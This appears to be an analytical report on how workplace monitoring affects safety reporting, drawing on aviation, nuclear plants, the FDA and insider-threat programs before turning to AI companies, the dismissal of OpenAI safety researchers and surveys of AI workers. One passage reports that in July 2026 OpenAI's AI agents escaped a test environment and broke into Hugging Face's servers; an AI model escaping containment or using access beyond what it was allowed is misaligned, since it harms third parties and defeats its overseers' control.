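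Flight data could help settle the question because it includes some problems whether or not anyone reports them. Suppose an airline's recorders flag 200 altitude errors one year and 150 the next, and pilots report 120 of them each year. The number of reports stays the same, but the share of errors reported rises from 60% to 80%. An airline could use this comparison to learn about its pilots' candor without identifying the pilots who kept quiet.

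### Chilled work environments in nuclear power

Nuclear plants in the United States check workers' backgrounds, test them for drugs and alcohol, restrict access to sensitive areas, and expect staff to report colleagues who behave strangely. They also need workers to point out leaking valves and bad procedures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore expects every plant to maintain a safety-conscious work environment, in which employees feel free to raise safety concerns with their managers or the NRC without fear of retaliation.

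Officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distinguish between a chilling effect, which discourages one person or a few from speaking up, and a chilled work environment, which discourages a whole group. The NRC can conclude that an environment is chilled without proving that anyone suffered retaliation.

In late 2015 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to investigate Watts Bar, a Tennessee nuclear plant owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). The NRC concluded from interviews, inspections and complaints that reactor operators feared retaliation and that people outside the control room were exerting undue influence on them, though it found no serious safety violation. It reported this to TVA the following March in a letter, *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* (2016), and gave TVA 30 days to produce a plan, including an assessment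 by people independent of the operators' department.

Inspectors returned in September and spoke to 136 employees in 17 focus groups and 22 interviews. For the focus groups, they randomly chose 10% to 20% of the staff in eight departments and grouped them only with colleagues of the same rank. Nearly all said they were willing to raise a nuclear safety concern, yet nearly half thought retaliation was possible, according to NRC's *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant* (2016). The inspectors looked for more specific signs of trouble, and the table lists the main ones.

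| Sign | What employees described |
|---|---|
| A narrow idea of safety | Many would not raise concerns they considered unrelated to nuclear safety, a group in which some put faulty procedures and unfinished repairs |
| Trust that stopped at the first supervisor | Most could talk to their immediate boss but hesitated to go higher |
| Pressure to keep to the schedule | Managers looked for other workers who were less likely to object |
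| Little response | The system for logging problems identified them but did not resolve them |
| Doubts about anonymity | Staff confused one survey with others that asked for their work unit, age range, gender and length of service |

The first sign is especially useful because a questionnaire could easily miss it. An employee can sincerely say that she would report any nuclear safety concern, then decide that a faulty procedure isn't one, so her answer would have little practical value.

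TVA's own inspector general hired consultants, who drew on more than 400 interviews. They report in *Request for Final Action* (TVA Office of the Inspector General, 2017) that a 2013 survey had already placed Watts Bar in the bottom tenth of the industry for its safety-conscious work environment. In 2015 TVA used a different survey company and cited the results as evidence of improvement, but the consultants thought the data did not support that claim.

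The interviews suggest why surveys of frightened staff can mislead. One manager recalled a senior leader ordering him to discipline a subordinate for letting employees answer a survey the way they did. When interviewers later asked workers about the chilled environment, some refused to talk, and one turned his badge around to hide his name. Another worker said his manager had sent him, and nobody else at the time, for a psychological fitness-for-duty test. The manager may have had a good reason, but employees may see a safety check as punishment if a manager can direct it at one person.

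These are individual accounts from people whom investigators had not picked at random. TVA accepted that the environment was chilled and that management had helped to cause it, but questioned the consultants' methods and said much of their information was out of date.

The NRC received 34 allegations about Watts Bar in 2016, more than about any other US plant. They averaged 2.3 a month until August and four a month afterwards, when TVA had already taken many steps to improve matters. The inspector general saw the increase as a warning that employees still didn't trust their managers. That is plausible, but the increase could also partly reflect greater confidence in the NRC, which had told everyone at the plant in its letter that it would listen.

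Watts Bar also shows how a safeguard can fail. According to an NRC enforcement notice, a 2009 order required TVA to check planned disciplinary actions for any chilling effect on other employees. The check is sensible because even a justified dismissal can frighten people who don't know the reason for it. But in March 2017, inspectors found that TVA had failed to implement requirements of the order.

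NRC (2020) later fined TVA $606,942 after investigators concluded that it had retaliated against two employees for raising concerns about a chilled environment. The regulator withdrew the fine the next year (*Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action and Order Imposing Civil Monetary Penalty*, NRC, 2021), so the case is not good evidence that TVA retaliated.

Employees may be reluctant to speak up in only part of a plant. At Palisades in Michigan, inspectors found in 2026 that most employees felt free to speak, but staff in supply chain and quality assurance hesitated to raise safety concerns. NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026) adds that managers had information that could have alerted them to the problem, and their efforts to fix it had not worked. The hesitation in quality assurance is especially worrying because that department's job is to find faults.

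### Dissent inside the regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own employees can formally object to its decisions. They can use the non-concurrence process to decline to endorse a document and explain why, or file a differing professional opinion to challenge a position the agency has already taken.

Many staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have doubted that dissent is safe. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, describes a 2015 staff survey in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*. About 77% of employees said it was safe to speak up at the NRC, but only 68% said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 64% thought people could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, also by the group, reports that only 15% would be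 willing to use a differing professional opinion to raise a safety concern. These figures measure attitudes and intentions, and some employees may have preferred to talk to their boss instead.

Evidence about what happens to people who dissent is much weaker. Utility Dive reported that in a 2016 survey of employees who had filed differing professional opinions, every respondent felt excluded from work and passed over for advancement. But the Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out that the results could have come from a single person.

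A formal dissent can also reach more readers than its writer expected. In a September 2026 letter, two senior members of Congress asked the NRC for every formal dissent about its current overhaul of nuclear regulation, along with management's replies (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Some employees might welcome the attention because it makes their objections harder to ignore, but others might write less frankly, or not at all, if they think their objections will become part of a political dispute.

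### Insider-threat programs

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of classified and sensitive documents. President Obama responded in October 2011 by ordering every agency that uses classified computer networks to set up a program against insider threats. Standards issued in 2012 require agencies to put a senior official in charge, monitor what people do on classified networks and train employees to report suspicious behavior. Analysts can combine computer records with personnel and security files.

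Obama's order forbids agencies to use these programs to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. This important limit is hard to apply because a whistleblower who copies files can set off the same alert as a spy. By the time someone has checked why she copied them, the agency may have discovered a confidential report.

### The Food and Drug Administration's scientists

A search for leaks can expose whistleblowers, as happened earlier at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2008 and 2009, scientists who reviewed medical devices told Congress and President Obama's transition team that managers had pressured them to approve devices against their scientific judgment. In 2010, after a manufacturer complained that confidential information about one of its products had reached the press, the agency installed monitoring software on five scientists' computers.

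The software took frequent screenshots and recorded keystrokes. It captured messages to congressional staff, to the scientists' lawyers and to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal whistleblowers. A contractor later put tens of thousands of pages of these records online, apparently by mistake. In 2012 some of the scientists sued, alleging that the agency had used what it found to harass or dismiss them.

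The FDA said it was looking for leaks of company secrets, which it is legally required to protect. In 2014 the inspector general of its parent department concluded that the FDA had reasonable grounds for concern about leaks but had not properly considered beforehand whether such intrusive monitoring was appropriate or how to keep it within legal limits. An agency with a legitimate reason to monitor someone can therefore still do it in a way that exposes protected reports.

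In June 2012 the Office of Special Counsel told federal agencies to review their monitoring policies. It warned them against deliberately targeting employees' confidential disclosures to the Office or to inspectors general, and said that monitoring an employee for whistleblowing could be retaliation. Agencies could still monitor employees for other purposes under the guidance.

The FDA case is strong evidence that monitoring can reveal protected communications. It also gives reason to expect a chilling effect, but nobody has measured whether other FDA scientists became less willing to report problems.

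### What federal surveys can and can't show

In its main staff survey, the federal government asks employees whether they can disclose a suspected violation of a law, rule or regulation without fear of reprisal. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the share who said they could not do so rose every year from 2010 to 2015, when it reached 13%, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Insider-threat programs began during this period, but the timing alone doesn't show that they contributed to the increase.

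But much else changed at the NRC over those years. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *2015 NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2016) mentions new senior leaders, office reorganizations and a major agency-wide initiative since 2012. Any of these could have made employees more nervous about speaking up.

Comparing agencies doesn't solve the problem, because those that monitor staff most closely also tend to hold more secrets, investigate more leaks and employ people whom the ordinary whistleblower laws protect less well. If their employees were more afraid, monitoring might not be the main reason. Agencies adopted insider-threat programs at different speeds, which might allow a better comparison if researchers knew when each agency began monitoring and when its employees found out. Even then, the survey would measure how afraid employees were, not how often they reported problems.

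The Office of Personnel Management, which runs the survey, canceled the 2025 edition, in a year when hundreds of thousands of employees left the government. Later results will be hard to compare with earlier ones, because the people who remain may differ from those who left. If the most worried employees resigned, the average could improve even if nobody who stayed felt safer.

### When monitoring and reporting can coexist

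Aviation separates the power to identify people from the power to punish them. The gatekeeper can name the crew but doesn't set their pay, and NASA knows who filed a report but can't suspend a license. At the FDA, the scientists had complained about the same agency that was recording their messages. An employee in that position has to trust her managers not to retaliate, whereas a pilot is partly protected because the people who know her name have little reason to harm her.

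Separation works only if people believe it will last. Denmark made it an offense to reveal a reporter's name, which gives controllers more assurance than a policy the next executive could withdraw. Watts Bar had a log for problems, an employee concerns program and a legal right to contact the NRC, but many workers thought the concerns program answered to management. Employees described having six to 16 managers in six years, so they might have had little reason to rely on even a good manager's promise.

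People also need evidence that reporting achieves something. NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts and publishes a monthly newsletter about what it has learned. After one alert, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to enlarge a painted marking that pilots might miss in bad weather. At Watts Bar, most employees didn't recall hearing the results of safety surveys or seeing changes before the next survey arrived.

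Pilots have an unusually strong reason to care about hazards because they are on board the aircraft. That may explain some of aviation's success with reporting, though workers at a nuclear plant are also close to the danger, and many at Watts Bar still did not speak up.

Aviation's approach is also best suited to honest mistakes. A pilot who misreads a chart can admit it, keep her license and help get the chart corrected. If she believes that her airline is falsifying maintenance records, immunity for her own errors helps her little. NASA can keep her name confidential, but the details of her report may still identify her.

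## Security measures and safety concerns inside AI companies

AI companies have good reason to watch their staff closely. Training a leading model is very expensive, but anyone who copies the files that hold its weights can run it without paying for the training. Research secrets attract spies too, because a rival that learns which of ten methods worked doesn't have to try the other nine. These secrets are harder to guard than files because employees can memorize them.

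Employees are an obvious target for spies because they already have access. In 2024 the Justice Department accused a Google software engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing more than 500 confidential AI files while secretly working for companies in China. Before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it told investors that people with false identities had been trying to get jobs there (Constantin, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, 2026). It also warned that competitors and people working for foreign governments might pressure its existing staff.

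### The recorder in the conference room

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. On October 13 the Justice Department said federal agents had arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, and charged him with planting it. A court filing says he used an AI tool meant for OpenAI staff to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation.

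A judge kept Alfozan in custody as a flight risk after prosecutors pointed to his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). By November 25 he was free on bond, and his lawyer was looking forward to defending the case, Combs reports in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

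The charges are unproven, but the case gives some idea of what a company can learn about an employee. The charging document includes a surveillance image of a man, identified as Alfozan, looking behind the television where the recorder had been. Investigators also know what he looked up with the AI tool. The engineer with the faulty test might leave a similar record if she asked such a tool how the test handles missing answers. This is an inference from a spying case, and it contains no evidence that OpenAI searches these records for people who raise safety concerns.

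### Years of warnings about security

Some former employees told Reuters that the recorder did not surprise them. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said staff had been warning its leaders and board about weak security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access to the code could see details of sensitive projects they didn't work on. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on the code-hosting site GitHub and the workplace chat service Slack.

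OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It also said the shared repository does not contain the model weights.

OpenAI employees evidently did warn about security internally, even to the board, although the public knows of the warnings only through the recollections of unnamed people. Some said that speaking up was futile, not that they were punished for it, because they came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote of AI leaders that it was "more important to them to move fast than to be secure".

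However, urging a company to protect its own secrets is fairly safe, since the company has an interest in doing so. Employees who gave these warnings may not be as willing to tell the board that someone had published a misleading safety score.

### Tighter controls

OpenAI has begun changing its approach to security, and other AI companies have also brought in former intelligence officers and restricted access to their offices. The table separates companies' own statements from Reuters and Financial Times reports based on unnamed sources.

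| Company | Measure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Restricted access to sensitive work | Company statement |
| OpenAI | Reassignment of a quarter of its production engineers to improve security | Press report |
| OpenAI | Recruitment from the CIA, turnstiles and closed-off "tented spaces" in its offices | Press report |
| Anthropic | Strict vetting of staff, access controls and insider-risk monitoring | Company statement |
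| Anthropic | Recruitment from US intelligence for roles that involve watching its own staff | Press report |
| Meta | A building for its Superintelligence Lab that other staff cannot enter | Press report |

OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, worked for the FBI for nearly 24 years, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran the National Security Agency. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA. Their careers don't show how they would treat an employee with a safety concern. But the presidential order that bars federal agencies from using insider-threat programs against lawful whistleblowers does not cover private companies' monitoring of their own staff.

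Anthropic's phrase "insider-risk monitoring" could mean anything from an alert about large downloads to software that reads private messages. An engineer worried about retaliation would want to know which of these it covers and whether her manager can see the results. In aviation, the person who can identify a pilot from flight data usually has no power over the pilot's career. A company could set up its insider-risk program similarly, but the phrase alone doesn't show whether Anthropic has.

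Restricting employees' access to each other's work can also prevent people from noticing faults. Suppose 400 engineers outside the testing team can read the code for a safety test, and each has an independent 1% chance of spotting a fault in it. The chance that at least one of them will is about 98%. If the company lets only ten of them read the code, the chance falls to about 10%. The restriction leaves a thief with fewer people to recruit, but the fault may remain. It also leaves a manager who receives an anonymous complaint about the fault with far fewer people to suspect.

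### The dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation, and Mikita Balesni also worked on it for OpenAI. Their colleague Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

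METR published its findings in late August. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Less than three weeks later, the company fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang.

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on October 1. OpenAI said at the time that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On October 8, the researchers published a letter disputing the claim, and each gave an account on social media.

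| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's response |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had failed to remove access she no longer needed, and she opened the email by accident |

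The letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, went to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. In it, the researchers deny being the source for a September article in The Information about new model designs that might be harder to monitor. They say the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such designs. They also mention a rumor about a board-level memo and say OpenAI never raised it with them.

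OpenAI replied on October 9 that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI had not said publicly by then what information each person had mishandled.

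The company also gave reporters an internal memo that it said staff had received on October 7. In it, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including keeping outside auditors and preserving an open culture, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

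The two sides seem to agree that Korbak communicated with METR, Balesni shared material with people outside the company, and Wang opened an email meant for an executive. The researchers say these actions were within their jobs and the norms of the time. According to the letter, Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and Wang reported her mistake to the executive within minutes.

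Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way, whereas OpenAI calls its policies clear. Both descriptions could be partly true, because a company can have a clear general rule against disclosing secrets but no settled rule about what its own outside investigator may see.

OpenAI's public explanations also leave some doubt about METR's part in the dispute. The company told Forlini about a pattern of violations and did not link the dismissals to communication with METR. But it told NPR that the mishandling of information went beyond work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was at least part of the problem.

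*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch and two other advocates (2026), stresses that the dismissals came days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which companies agreed to work with independent evaluators. The timing is awkward for OpenAI, but it doesn't establish a motive. A company that gives outsiders more access may also become stricter about which employees speak to them and what they share.

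Earlier disputes may have made some colleagues readier to believe the researchers. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign an agreement never to disparage the company, though it later backed down. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe another dispute, in which OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argue that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. An employer may also struggle to prove that it wasn't, especially if it keeps the details of a personnel investigation private.

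### What the dismissals can show about fear

In their letter, Korbak and two others say they worry that what people have heard about the dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to speak. They may well be right, and they probably still know many people at OpenAI, but their account is secondhand and they are in a dispute with the company. They don't say how many colleagues were afraid or identify any concern that someone then kept quiet about.

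The letter also says that employees could raise safety concerns and disagree openly until the dismissals. This is a recollection rather than a measurement, but it is useful because it comes from critics of the company. It suggests that people in their part of OpenAI had not felt especially frightened before then, even though the company already had secrets to protect. Employees elsewhere may have felt differently.

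The dismissals could frighten colleagues even if OpenAI's account is correct. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the engineer with the faulty test thinks her chance of being punished for speaking up is 2% if OpenAI's account is true and 20% if the researchers' account is true. If she thinks there is a one in three chance that the researchers' account is true, her overall estimate is 8% (2/3 × 2% + 1/3 × 20%). That is just above the 7.5% at which she stops speaking up under the values used earlier, so she stays silent even though she thinks OpenAI is probably telling the truth. An employer may therefore need to do more than deny retaliation.

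A vague explanation for a dismissal can make other employees more afraid to speak up. If they knew which disclosure had led to it, they could avoid that and still speak freely about everything else. Without such details, a cautious person might avoid outside researchers altogether or stop criticizing the company's safety work in meetings. Employers can have good reasons to withhold details, including the privacy of the people they dismiss and the sensitivity of the information. The US nuclear regulator tried to address this problem by ordering the Tennessee Valley Authority to check planned discipline for its effect on other employees, but inspectors found that the company had not fully carried out the order.

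Wang says OpenAI fired her for a mistake she had reported herself. A pilot who promptly reports an honest mistake to NASA gets immunity, but Wang had none. Colleagues who believe her might hesitate to report their own mistakes. OpenAI says the three had violated its policies more than once, so the email may not have been the only reason she was fired.

The disputed conduct was mostly contact with outside organizations that OpenAI had brought in or whose cooperation its staff needed. Any chilling effect might therefore fall mainly on work with evaluators, and an engineer might still be willing to tell her manager about a bug. That would still be serious, because outside evaluators can find problems that insiders miss, and they rely on insiders to explain what the records mean.

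The case provides no direct evidence about monitoring. It is unclear whether OpenAI's investigators relied on access logs or saved messages, and according to Wang, the company learned about the email because she reported it. The Justice Department announced the arrest over the recorder less than two weeks after the dismissals became public, and the company was already tightening its security. If OpenAI staff reported fewer concerns that autumn, the dismissals, the arrest or the tighter security could have contributed, and it would be hard to separate their effects.

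### Surveys of AI workers

An October 2026 survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, appeared to show widespread silence in the AI industry. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of the AI workers surveyed said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once.

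The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, although the headline calls them all safety concerns. Someone who didn't say during a sales presentation that a chatbot was slower than advertised would count the same as someone who hid a dangerous fault. The category "AI workers" is broad and could include people who build ordinary business software with someone else's model. Without reliable details of whom the agency surveyed and how it found them, the 82% can't serve as an estimate for leading AI companies.

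Even if the 82% figure is accurate, it is not unusually high. Milliken and colleagues found a similar figure, 85%, in interviews across a variety of industries more than 20 years ago. Both figures include anyone who kept quiet even once, so neither measures how often people stay silent.

Of the respondents asked why they had stayed silent, 42% mentioned fear that the industry would blacklist them, and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity. These fears are plausible in an industry where a few companies employ most of the specialists in some fields and pay them partly in shares. But the main question covered only people who stayed silent because speaking up felt professionally risky. It left out those who kept quiet because they expected nothing to change, so the survey can't show which reason is more common.

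The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection for people who report concerns about AI. It has been running a more relevant survey, developed with Coventry University, for employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI. The questions cover what might stop employees from speaking up, which channels they could use and how companies evaluate concerns. AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

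AIWI advises people to answer on a personal device and a private network, and provides a code they can scan to switch from a work computer. This advice is sensible whether or not any employer looks at the answers, because a frightened employee may not want to take the risk. The advice isn't evidence that any of the six companies monitors this kind of activity.

AIWI's attempts to reassure people also conflict with its need to check who they are. It says it collects no metadata, but the same page says it monitors metadata about how people complete the survey to help detect false responses. A cautious engineer who notices the contradiction may decide not to take the survey, while people with a grievance may be especially keen to take part. The results could therefore understate or overstate how common fear is, and AIWI will need to explain how it recruited people and how many responded.

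*The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, The Cognitive Revolution's summary of a podcast interview with AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, reports that most of the employees AIWI had surveyed at leading companies did not know whether their employer had an internal whistleblowing policy. The summary gives no sample size. If the finding is right, fear is not the only obstacle to speaking up, because employees also need to know where to report concerns. AIWI has also quoted insiders who distrust their companies' channels, but a few quotations chosen by a campaign group cannot show how common that distrust is.

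### Employees who disagree in the open

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier, an open letter asking for a slowdown in the development of the most advanced AI. The signers included 394 OpenAI employees, according to Korbak and colleagues. They openly supported a policy that could delay their employer's products and reduce the value of their own shares. Their decision to sign is stronger evidence that some employees will speak up than a survey answer about whether they would dare.

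Signing a petition is much safer than reporting a fault, though. A company can't easily punish 394 people for the same opinion, and each additional signature makes the others safer. The engineer who knows about the faulty test may be the only person who can report it. She would be criticizing specific work by people she sees every day, whereas the petition addressed the whole industry. Someone could therefore sign the petition and still not report the test.

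The petition also came before the October dismissals, so it can't show how willing people were to speak afterwards. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the letter made popular, but she says OpenAI cited the email rather than her views on a slowdown as its reason for firing her.

Google DeepMind staff in London have objected to a non-disparagement agreement that many had to sign to get their jobs. Wilkins writes in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post report, that dozens joined an internal discussion about the agreement and some criticized it openly. One employee told the Post that the agreement's purpose was "to basically intimidate people", even if Google could not enforce it.

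These employees seem to have felt fairly free to criticize their employer to one another, but less free to do so in public. The newspaper's sources remained anonymous. Fear of speaking publicly may not stop someone from reporting a problem internally, and might even encourage her to do so if it leaves her no other way to get the problem fixed. That fear can also weaken her position inside the company, because managers have less reason to act on a warning if they know she can't take it elsewhere.

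### Where an employee can take a concern

AIWI reports that in all six cases it examined of publicly known AI whistleblowers, the person tried internal channels before going outside, and the company made some kind of change. Similarly, about three quarters of award recipients in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program had first tried to resolve the problem inside their organization, according to *Call on AI Companies*, a post from AIWI's campaign for more openness about reporting systems. AIWI also counted 16 cases in which people went anonymously to journalists.

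These cases can't show how well internal channels work, because an employee whose manager fixes a problem as soon as it's raised has no reason to go to a journalist and never appears on such a list. The anonymous cases may also differ from the named ones, since someone who fears exposure might avoid internal channels from the start.

AIWI reported that five of the six AI companies it assessed in 2025 had not published their whistleblowing policies. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that OpenAI's reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest developers to have an internal channel through which employees responsible for managing serious safety risks can anonymously report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law. The company must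 send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and response, which could ease the common worry that nothing will happen. Other states considered similar protections. A Colorado bill would have covered substantial risks to public safety even when the developer had broken no law, according to LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025). California's channel is less useful to an engineer whose test has an ordinary bug, because the bug may not be a catastrophic danger and she may not be one of the employees the law covers. Even if she can report anonymously, the company still has a record of who opened the test results.

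## What the evidence predicts for AI companies and how to test it

Nobody has measured how monitoring affects safety reports at an AI company, so predictions have to rely on research from other workplaces, and much of that research measures intentions to report rather than actual reporting. Mrowiec (2022), in *Factors influencing internal whistleblowing*, reviewed 112 papers and found that 62% of the empirical ones used surveys, usually about hypothetical situations, and only 7% analyzed existing records.

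The table gives six predictions, each with a rough judgment of how likely it is to be right and an observation that would count against it.

| Prediction | Confidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading staff messages deters more informal discussion than logging access to weights | Fairly high | Discussion falls just as much in teams that have only access logs |
| Where the company reads messages, people raise more concerns in person | Moderate | Written concerns hold steady, or they fall and spoken ones don't rise |
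| Monitoring sends few concerns outside the company unless managers also ignore or punish people who speak up | Low | Outside reports rise after monitoring begins, even where employees trust internal channels |
| An unexplained dismissal silences more colleagues than an explained one | Moderate | Colleagues withhold just as much after a clearly explained dismissal |
| Employees who learn that the company treats complaints as a sign of risk complain less | High | They raise as many of the problems they notice as before |
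| Monitoring has the most effect on people who would lose most if dismissed | Moderate | Silence rises equally among people with little to lose |

### Access logs and message reading

Few employees need to open the weights, and most safety concerns have nothing to do with who opened them. The engineer with the faulty test works with test results, so a log of access to those results would help her manager identify her, but a log of access to the weights would not.

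Message reading affects her earlier, when she wants to ask a friend whether the missing answers look odd. She isn't yet sure there is a problem, so she expects little benefit from asking. Suppose she sees a 3% chance that the question leads to a fix she values at 100, and a 0.5% chance that it leads to a punishment she values at −400. She asks, because the expected benefit is 3 and the expected harm is 2. If message reading raises the chance of punishment to 1%, the expected harm rises to 4 and she keeps quiet. Monitoring can therefore deter employees from raising an early doubt more easily than from submitting a finished report, and many reports begin as early doubts.

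The evidence for this prediction is indirect. Workers in the Chinese phone factory hid useful methods when managers could watch them work. Participants in the FAU scenario study were more anxious when managers had access to monitoring data, but this is evidence about attitudes, not behavior. Neither study compared access logs with message reading. The difference in effect between logs and message reading could be small if software scans messages only for stolen files and no manager can search the messages.

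### Where concerns go

People who distrust a written channel can often talk face to face instead. After the Snowden disclosures, US journalists said they relied more on meeting sources in person. An engineer who shares an office with her colleagues can do this easily, but a remote engineer may have no unmonitored way to reach them.

The company could easily mistake this change for a fall in the number of faults. To find out whether concerns had moved or disappeared, a researcher could ask employees how they raised their most recent one.

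It is harder to predict whether monitoring would lead employees to take concerns outside the company. Mrowiec cites a 1993 study by Barnett and colleagues in which companies reported significantly fewer external disclosures after adopting internal reporting procedures. This suggests that some people report externally because they have no good way to report internally, though the companies may not have known about every disclosure. The large share of US sexual harassment charges that allege retaliation suggests that punishment can also lead people to report externally.

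Monitoring designed to catch leaks also makes it riskier for employees to contact a journalist or an outside evaluator. It could therefore reduce both internal and outside reports, so a fall in outside reports would not show that employees had come to trust the company.

### Dismissals without a clear explanation

Some employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed had become cautious because of what happened to a coworker. When a company explains a dismissal vaguely, cautious colleagues have more to avoid because they can't tell exactly what led to it.

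Korbak and colleagues wrote that their dismissals left OpenAI's staff "guessing where the line is", and they asked the company to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organizations. This suggests a way to test the prediction. If uncertainty about the rules keeps people quiet, clear rules should restore some of the lost contact with outsiders, even if OpenAI never explains the dismissals. If contact remains low, employees may fear punishment whatever the rules say. OpenAI could also have restricted outside work for other reasons, so a researcher would need to count both the requests for contact that employees made and those the company approved.

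### When a complaint counts as a warning sign

An insider-risk program may look for resentful employees, because resentment sometimes comes before a leak or sabotage. Someone who keeps objecting to a launch can look resentful, so it is easy to see why a company might treat safety complaints as a warning sign. It is unclear whether any leading AI company does this.

Suppose a company has 4,000 employees, 400 of whom often criticize its safety work. Four employees are planning a leak, and two of them are critics. A critic is then nine times as likely as anyone else to be planning a leak (2 in 400 compared with 2 in 3,600). If an analyst treated criticism as a warning sign for this reason and investigated all 400 critics, 398 of the people investigated would not be planning a leak, and the investigations would teach everyone else not to criticize.

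This is the safest of the predictions because employees would see a higher chance of punishment and have more to fear, so it holds whether they decide by calculation or by fear. The Watts Bar worker's account of being singled out for a psychological test fits this prediction, though it doesn't prove that such tests silenced anyone. A company could largely avoid the problem by keeping safety complaints out of its risk scores and telling employees so.

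### Who has the most to lose

AI engineers have some reasons to be bolder than most employees. Many could find another well-paid job quickly, and some joined their company because they worry about what AI could do. In at least 87% of the cases Beri and Baker studied, the whistleblower appeared to have a moral motive. But the sample included only people who had spoken up, so it can't show how many equally committed colleagues stayed silent.

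*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a petition with 1,171 signers, is also weaker evidence of boldness than its size suggests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, so a junior employee there had little reason to expect punishment for doing the same. The signers also asked the US government to support work on the tools needed to pace AI development, and did not ask any company to slow down on its own.

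Other features of these jobs encourage caution. An employee who loses her job usually loses her unvested shares, which she would have earned by staying longer. If her visa depends on the job, she may also have to leave the country. Demand for her skills is less reassuring if only a few companies do the work she wants, because their managers may know one another.

Suppose the engineer's expected benefit from speaking up is 30, as in the earlier example. If she could replace her job within a month, the harm from punishment might be 200, and she would speak up as long as the chance of punishment was below 15% (30 ÷ 200). If she would also lose her shares and her visa, the harm might be 1,200, and the limit would fall to 2.5%. Caring twice as much about the fault would raise that limit only to 5%. The same monitoring could therefore silence her without affecting a colleague who has less to lose.

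The natural experiments on unemployment benefits and immigration enforcement support this prediction, because actual complaints changed when the risk of complaining changed. Most of those workers had very different jobs from AI engineers, so confidence is only moderate. Companies usually set vesting dates well in advance, so a researcher could compare how often the same people raise concerns before and after a large block of shares vests. But few people at one company reach such a date in the same month, and some leave soon afterward.

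### Why a count of reports misleads

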